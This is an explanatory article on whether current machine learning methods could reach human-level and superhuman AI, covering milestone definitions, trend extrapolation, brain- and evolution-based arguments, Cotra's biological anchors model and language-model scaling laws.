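# Arguments that current machine learning methods could reach human-level and superhuman AI

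## What the claim says and how the arguments for it are built

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work for which people need intelligence. Since the early 2010s, most progress has come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a program's rules to examples instead of engineers writing them. The most capable systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are very large neural networks fitted in this way. Some researchers argue that these techniques, with more computation and data, are enough to produce human-level AI, meaning AI that performs about as well as people across intellectual tasks. They expect this to lead to superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which would clearly outperform the best human experts, or even large organisations of people, across most such tasks. Others think these techniques lack something essential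 that nobody has found yet.

The usual formulation of the claim goes back to Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2016 he described the possibility of "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of people building such a system was above 10%. His main reason was that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that tried to work out how to think.

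AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a catalogue of published objections, uses Christiano's wording. "Current methods" here means techniques that engineers already know, involving no "qualitatively new ideas". The compilers concede that they have not defined the term precisely, and it is hard to see how they could have. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, a year after Christiano wrote. It is unclear whether it was a qualitatively new idea or a better way of doing what people already did.

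*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes "evolutions" of the present paradigm from "paradigm shifts". A change is an evolution if a large research community is already working on it with leading models. Longer memory and learning after deployment are examples. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising networks. The report describes a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe is insufficient for human-level AI, and says that some of the evolutions will probably be necessary. So people who disagree about whether current methods are enough may be predicting the same thing, and differ only on whether next year's improvements count as current methods. The distinction isn't always clear, since the report lists world models, which are internal representations that let a system simulate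 what would happen if it acted, both as a possible paradigm shift and as part of the paradigm's evolution.

Christiano's essay uses a more practical test, under which a method counts as current if somebody can already write the code and say that it might work with enough computing power and some tuning. A new network architecture trained in the usual way passes, as does a new training signal, such as a new kind of scored exercise. A plan that begins with discovering how the brain forms concepts fails. By this test, current methods are neural networks trained by gradient descent on large datasets and by reinforcement learning, with tools and more computation when answering.

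The claim is only about performance. AI Impacts deliberately left out of its catalogue arguments that a machine might perform as well as a person yet lack some inner feature, such as consciousness or true understanding. This is in line with the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that systems with apparently intelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. A reader can therefore accept that current methods will produce human-level AI and hold any view about whether it would be conscious.

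### How a present-day system is made

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the output is noise. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives passages from a huge collection of text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The error for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. The error is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average of these errors is the loss. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After a very large number of these steps, the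 network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict text.

A pretrained network only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions and complete tasks, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from a person, another model, or a mechanical check. Tasks that allow a quick and reliable mechanical check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, are called verifiable tasks. These later stages used to be a small addition to pretraining, but according to Genewein and colleagues, they have started to match and overtake it over the last year in the computation they use.

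Developers then freeze the parameters, so a user has the same model on the hundredth day as on the first. The surrounding software may supply it with new notes or documents.

Two further techniques improve a model's performance without changing its parameters. The first uses more computation on each answer. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, or produces many candidate answers and searches among them. The second connects the model to tools. Software around the model, often called scaffolding, passes its output to a search engine or a program that runs code, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. A model that works this way is called an agent.

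### The finish lines

Definitions of human-level AI differ widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for a third. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, uses a series of progressively higher milestones. The 2018 charter of the AI company OpenAI contains an older definition that is still widely quoted, including by METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

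| Milestone | Set by | What the AI must do | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | The same for every occupation | Yes, including surgeons and truck drivers |
| AGI | OpenAI's charter, in METR | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not specified |
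| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | Match the median human on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Superintelligence | Genewein and colleagues | Exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks | Not excluded, but forecasts for robotics are out of scope |
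| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Automate AI research fully, choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the top human researcher | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | Equal or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the test is to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | No |
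| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project | Stand above the best human by twice the distance between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |

The two survey milestones look nearly identical. An occupation is made up of tasks, and both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Yet the years by which the researchers gave them even odds of happening are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The difference in wording alone may explain the gap, or it may matter that only the question about occupations followed a series of questions about particular jobs. The questionnaire's wording contradicts *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that describes full automation of labour as requiring economic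 deployment as well as capability. Whatever the explanation, such a large gap between two descriptions of almost the same event is a reason to distrust any single date from a survey.

Definitions of "superintelligence" vary in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues illustrate theirs with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The AI would have to outdo them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The AI Futures Project compares its superintelligence with individual people, so a system could meet that definition and still fall short of an entire research field, unless many copies of it worked together well. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would fall somewhere between the AGI and the superintelligence of the Google DeepMind report, which mentions expert-level performance across the board as an intermediate case.

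The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are narrower than any of these, so either could arrive while AI is still mediocre at law or medicine. They are included because they might speed up the development of better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on it than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

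Whether a definition includes physical work makes a large difference. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a much-cited question about AGI whose conditions include general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this as too strict, because robotics lags behind and an AI could do remote jobs or help with science without it. The review finds the definition too lax in other ways, because it doesn't cover long projects or new scientific insight. Definitions also differ, less visibly, on price. The survey milestones require AI to be cheaper than people, the Forecasting Research Institute allows it to cost five times as much, and Genewein and colleagues set no limit.

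### "Could reach" and "will reach by"

The claim that current methods *could* reach one of these lines means that they are sufficient, given amounts of computation and data that people can actually obtain. This limit matters because, with unlimited computation, exhaustive search would solve almost any well-defined problem. In practice, as Genewein and colleagues point out, brute force fails on chess and virtually everything else beyond toy problems.

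A forecast that AI *will* reach the line by a certain year also assumes a rate of progress and certain conditions in the world. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Respondents to the survey question on high-level machine intelligence were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A war that cut off the supply of chips would make many dated forecasts wrong without weakening the claim that current methods could be enough. Proof that neural networks cannot learn some necessary skill would undermine both the forecasts and that claim.

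The Forecasting Research Institute partly separated the two kinds of question. Its experts first estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists (the median was 80%). They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. Neither estimate is about current methods. An expert may be confident of AGI this century because decades leave time for new ideas, and that expert's 80% doesn't support Christiano's claim. Shorter forecasts leave less time for new ideas, so someone who expects AGI within a few years usually believes that something close to current methods will produce it.

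### What an extrapolation argument needs

Many of the arguments for the claim take a measured trend, extend it to a future point and infer what AI will be able to do there. An extrapolation argument of this kind needs four premises:

1. Somebody has measured a trend.
2. The causes of the trend will continue.
3. The measured quantity tracks real ability.
4. The ability at the end of the extended line is the one that the conclusion names.

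The AI Futures Project, for example, starts its forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating a trend measured by METR. METR gives AI systems software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and computes a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. The project decides what horizon an Automated Coder would have, then extends the curve to find the date when it reaches that level.

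The available measurements are coarse. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, after METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The figure roughly doubled in 18 days because of when METR published the new model's result, so estimating a trend requires results from a series of models over years.

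It is less certain that the causes of this trend will continue. Computation, research staff and data have all been growing fast, and the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will slow as it meets limits on chip production, investment or energy. That would slow progress, though AI that speeds up AI research would have the opposite effect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews a March 2025 prediction that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answering time and agent scaffolding would all keep producing gains through 2028, and finds that so far all four have. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which supports extrapolating for a few years but certainly not thirty.

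Another step is to infer real-world ability from test results. METR's tasks are a sample of software work, and scores on a benchmark (a standard test) can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues list the ways this happens: test questions leak into the training data, developers optimise for the score, and scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

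The last premise relies most openly on guesswork. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, growing from *H*₀ to a target *H* takes *d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) months. From 3.1 hours, one working month (about 167 hours) is 5.8 doublings away, and one working year (about 2,000 hours) is 9.3. With a doubling time of six months, chosen only for illustration, reaching the first target would take just under three years and the second more than four and a half. No measurement shows which target amounts to replacing a coding staff, and the AI Futures Project calls its own choice a guess. An Automated Coder is also not yet human-level AI, and to get from skill at AI research to skill at everything else, the model uses a conversion that its builders describe as "very rough".

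Some extrapolations give much weaker grounds for saying when a trend would reach AGI. The AI Futures Project also considers extending the revenue of the leading AI companies, which it put at about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of that growth would bring revenue to roughly $100 trillion a year, most of the world's economic output, but nobody can say what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

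## Arguments from the human brain and from evolution

A forecast of human-level AI needs an endpoint as well as a trend. The human brain is an obvious endpoint because it already does everything human-level AI would have to do. Researchers have used the brain to argue that such AI is possible and to estimate how much computation it would take.

### Why human-level AI should be possible

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out two versions of the argument. In the first, the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation will be human-level AI. In the second, evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something comparable much faster.

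Critics of the argument usually deny that a computer can imitate the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that, if so, engineers could build devices that use the same processes. A non-physical influence on the brain might block the argument, but he sees little evidence for one strong enough to do so.

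Chalmers's argument gives very little support to the claim that current methods could reach human-level AI. When he concludes that human-level AI will arrive "before long", he means within centuries. In 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. A person can accept all his premises and still think that neural networks will never reach human-level AI.

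The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same kind of argument and added an estimate of the hardware needed. He compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible for heavy bodies long before people built aeroplanes. In 1998 he estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain and expected affordable machines of that speed in the 2020s. Graphics cards for home computers now reach roughly that speed. His estimate covers only hardware, and these cards still need the right program to do anything intelligent.

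### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in the argument from evolution. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, anyone who asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth may therefore be no evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce.

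How strongly the evolution of humans suggests that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in the theory of evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random pick from all observers of some relevant kind. If that kind is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, so its success on Earth is no evidence that it was easy. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses with many observers. It favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. This is suspiciously strong, and the same rule would also make people certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they gave the idea any probability to begin with.

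Anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption has to look for evolutionary successes that observers were not bound to find, such as echolocation. If we initially think it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers have echolocation, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. This much intelligence therefore does not seem to require extraordinary luck to evolve, given a worm's nervous system and the Earth's environment.

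The evidence is weaker for the earliest and latest steps toward human intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and evolving nervous systems may have been the improbable step. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by wiping out their nearest rivals. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways it could be hard, so the argument should raise people's confidence somewhat.

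Their objection does not affect the simulation version of the argument, because that version starts from a brain that already exists, however improbable its origin. It also does not affect evidence from machine learning, because human existence did not guarantee that gradient descent would produce systems able to write programs.

Repeating evolution on a computer is not practical. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they thought the gap would remain even if hardware kept improving at its historical rate for another century. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for parasites and immune systems and the recurrence of mutations that had always been lethal. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say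 whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. The practical case therefore depends on engineers having a much better search method than natural selection.

### From "possible" to "possible with current methods"

One argument that current machine learning methods could reach human-level AI rests on two claims about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of what people call thinking, runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. The second is that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain. If both are right, human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning procedure on a large scale, which would also fairly describe current machine learning.

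The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the cortex uses a uniform algorithm. He noted that different regions of the cortex have similar layered structures, and suggested that they do different jobs mainly because they receive different inputs. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT later tested this on newborn ferrets by rerouting signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could see with it, though less sharply than normal.

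The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons. With roughly 17,000 or more synapses for every bit, the genome cannot specify each connection separately. It can still contain compact rules that produce many innate abilities and expectations. For example, a foal walks within hours of birth, and Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allows that babies may start with expectations about faces, objects and the structure of language.

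The evidence for the scaling claim comes from Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. This suggests that human brains evolved from ape brains without a new kind of tissue, but it doesn't show that the wiring stayed the same. Total neuron count is also a poor guide to intelligence, since African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them in the cerebellum.

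Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in 2014 that the cortex probably uses a varied set of elementary computations rather than one repeated circuit. If so, engineers would have more to discover.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that the cortex is largely uniform but thinks current methods are the wrong ones. In his view, the cortex learns to predict what will happen, while innate drives in older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem determine which plans a person acts on. A language model works very differently, getting most of its ability by imitating text people have written. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of human-level AI until somebody discovers a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, which might run on modest hardware.

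If he is right, the brain shows that a fairly simple learning algorithm is enough for human-level intelligence, but not that engineers already have it. A different algorithm might also work, as Moravec's comparison with aeroplanes suggests, since they fly without flapping their wings. But evidence that gradient descent is such an algorithm has to come from the performance of the systems it produces.

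### How much computation the brain performs

Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the estimates in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One method is to count the signals that pass through the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Each synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), the brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain does.

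The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that running a very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP per second and that running an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to about 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments would add another three or four orders of magnitude.

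Knowing how much computation it takes to run a brain-sized system is not enough to estimate how much it takes to train one. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, but an artificial network may need far more experience than a person to reach the same ability.

### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to forecast from such figures when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody would be able to afford it.

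Most of the weight in Cotra's model falls on three "neural network" anchors, which share a formula:

training compute = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*ᵅ)

*F* is the number of operations the system performs in the time a person would experience as one second. Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ by ten because she expected artificial designs to be less efficient. *P* is the number of parameters, which she estimated at about 3 × 10¹⁴ from the usual ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks. The expression in brackets is the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, doubling the parameters raises that number by about 74%.

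*H*, her largest source of uncertainty, is the effective horizon, or how much experience the system needs before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately. Someone training a model to master new professions might have to let it work for the equivalent of months before scoring the attempt. But people can reward steps that usually lead to good results, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

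For the medium-horizon anchor, the median *H* is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and her median result implies about 10¹⁴ training examples. Training would therefore take 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴, or roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
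|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's operations from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
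| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because companies could nearly have afforded such a training run already. She reasoned that if a run of that size were enough, somebody would probably have done it, or at least have built models with a huge economic effect. She used the same reasoning to remove the lowest values from all the anchors.

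She then compares the compute required with the compute that developers could afford. In her main forecast, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches about 1% of the output of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the medium-horizon requirement every two years until it falls to a thousandth of its 2020 level. It reaches that minimum, 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, in 2040, and affordable compute reaches the same amount in about 2044.

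Doing this for every anchor and weighting the results gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*.

### Criticism, and what happened next

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied in 2021 with the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He mainly objected that we can learn almost nothing from the brain's use of resources about a machine that works differently. He also expected somebody to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if neural networks were going to succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably discover something better before then.

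Alexander's *Open Thread 422* relays a more specific criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged how far artificial systems lag behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argues that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about the state of learning algorithms in 2020.

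Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats it as a way to limit the plausible range. Shulman and Bostrom's objection applies to using the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because if evolution was extraordinarily lucky, spending 10⁴¹ FLOP on a repeat would usually produce nothing intelligent. The figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Cotra has a better reason for her 90% confidence that this much computation would suffice: machine learning already does tasks such as recognising objects with vastly less computation than evolution used. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than she estimates animal brains collectively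 perform in one second.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander checks the inputs against six years of data, using John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Her allowance of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 is also near the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4, one of that year's largest training runs. Her serious error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The measured figure was 3. Computation also grew somewhat faster than she expected, so effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

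Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could not work on it directly. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that much of the forecast might depend on a few inputs like this one. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* supports this point. It put the forecasts of a panel of successful forecasters into Cotra's model and found that most of the difference in the resulting dates came from the estimates of how fast hardware prices fall and spending grows.

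When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model by the AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved to 2030. The medium-horizon anchor gives the same year. Starting from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and counting the previous five years of algorithmic gains, growth of 10.7-fold a year reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2030. But this requires algorithms to become some 60,000 times as efficient between 2020 and 2030, and Cotra capped the gain for this anchor at 1,000. With that cap, physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year would reach the target in about 2034.

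Alexander thinks the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the extremes cancel out and the medium horizon alone gives nearly the same forecast. He also rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before a system gets feedback in training, with METR's, which is the length of task the system can complete afterwards. If a system trained mostly on quick feedback can then do hours of work, that is evidence *for* the short-horizon anchor, since it shows that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones.

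Yudkowsky predicted a new approach. Alexander concludes that none had appeared by early 2026, but that the existing approach had improved quickly enough to make Yudkowsky right about the shorter timeline anyway.

Cotra had moved in the same direction well before then. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Progress had been faster than she expected, but the biggest change was in the kind of AI she thought was needed. She now thought that AI able to automate most of the work of AI research would be enough, and that developers might train it largely on short tasks. In March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she reported that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already looked much too conservative.

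## Scaling laws and what lower prediction error implies

Estimates based on the brain suggest how much computation might be enough, but they don't measure how extra computation affects a neural network. Since 2020, researchers have measured this for pretraining. As networks, datasets and training compute grow together, the prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve described by a short formula called a scaling law. Scaling laws are strong evidence that more computation makes networks better at predicting text. Whether they are also evidence that networks will reach human-level ability depends on how prediction relates to other abilities.

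### The formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads. When neither data nor compute held the network back, the loss depended on the number of parameters, *N*, as follows:

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. A similar law for compute has an exponent of 0.050, so a hundredfold increase in compute, used efficiently, multiplies the loss by 0.79. The network's shape hardly mattered, since wide, shallow networks usually had losses within a few percent of narrow, deep ones with the same number of parameters. The curves showed no sign of flattening, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must do so eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

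Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this limit into the formula. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *L* is the average loss per token, in the same units as −ln *p*.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In theory it is the randomness of text itself.
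- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters.
- *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The exponents determine how quickly more parameters and more data help.

Training a network with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of data takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more data. Kaplan and colleagues' law implies that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should be about 3.2 times as large. They attributed much of the disagreement to a flaw in the earlier experiments, which lowered the learning rate on the same schedule in every run, regardless of its length, and so made short runs look worse than necessary.

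To test this result, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Prediction error does fall regularly with scale, but developers had been using an inaccurate version of the scaling law and had made their models much too large for their data.

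The constants also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its authors confirmed, and the printed constants were too heavily rounded. The unrounded original and the refit are:

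- Original: *L* = 1.6934 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³³⁹² + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸⁴⁹
- Refit: *L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

The original constants imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself used about 20, which is the ratio the refit implies.

### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

For Chinchilla, *N* is 7 × 10¹⁰ and *D* is 1.4 × 10¹². With the refitted constants, *N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ is about 5,915, so the parameter term is 482.01/5,915, or 0.0815. *D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸ is about 27,740, which makes the data term 0.0752. Adding *E* gives a loss of 1.974. Making both the network and the dataset ten times as large raises compute a hundredfold, from 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

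| Constants | Model | Parameter term | Data term | *E* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | Chinchilla | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.8172 | 1.9739 |
| Refit | Ten times both | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8172 | 1.8862 |
| Original | Chinchilla | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.6934 | 1.9209 |
| Original | Ten times both | 0.0390 | 0.0738 | 1.6934 | 1.8062 |

With the refit, a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by 0.088, or 4%. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. The percentage drop in loss is small because most of the loss is *E*, which no model can remove. The part above *E*, called the reducible loss, falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. Another hundredfold increase would lower it by only 0.039.

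The two fits' estimates of *E* differ by 0.124, which is more than the reduction in loss from the hundredfold increase. Under the original constants, the larger model's predicted loss is below the refit's minimum. So the formula can describe how loss falls within the range of the experiments and still leave a lot of doubt about how far a model is from perfect prediction.

### Why better prediction might require general abilities

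Gwern Branwen's essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, makes the best-known case that a falling loss leads to intelligence. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data. Increasingly sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, because it is the easiest way to predict all the data.

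Branwen starts with what a network has to learn at each stage of training. Guessing characters at random gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. By then the model has learned the easy patterns, and the remaining errors come from harder questions, such as whether someone who died ten sentences ago can speak, or whether ice cream put in a freezer melts. A model that makes fewer of these errors must somehow represent the facts and the reasoning behind the text.

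A network could instead memorise the answers. Branwen replies that memorising takes up little space only when there is little to memorise. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, but not every sum on the internet. With enough varied data, the general procedure predicts better for its size, and training should eventually favour it. The same reasoning applies to learning itself. If text contains countless different tasks, each with a few examples, a general procedure for learning a new task from examples will lower the loss more than a separate method for each task.

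GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and a similar design. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but given a few examples in its prompt, it could unscramble anagrams, translate sentences or do arithmetic with no change to its parameters. Many researchers had believed that this kind of learning would need specially designed algorithms, so its appearance in a larger version of an existing system was evidence for the scaling hypothesis. It was weaker evidence that the learning was fully general, since the examples might mainly have helped GPT-3 recognise which familiar task it was facing.

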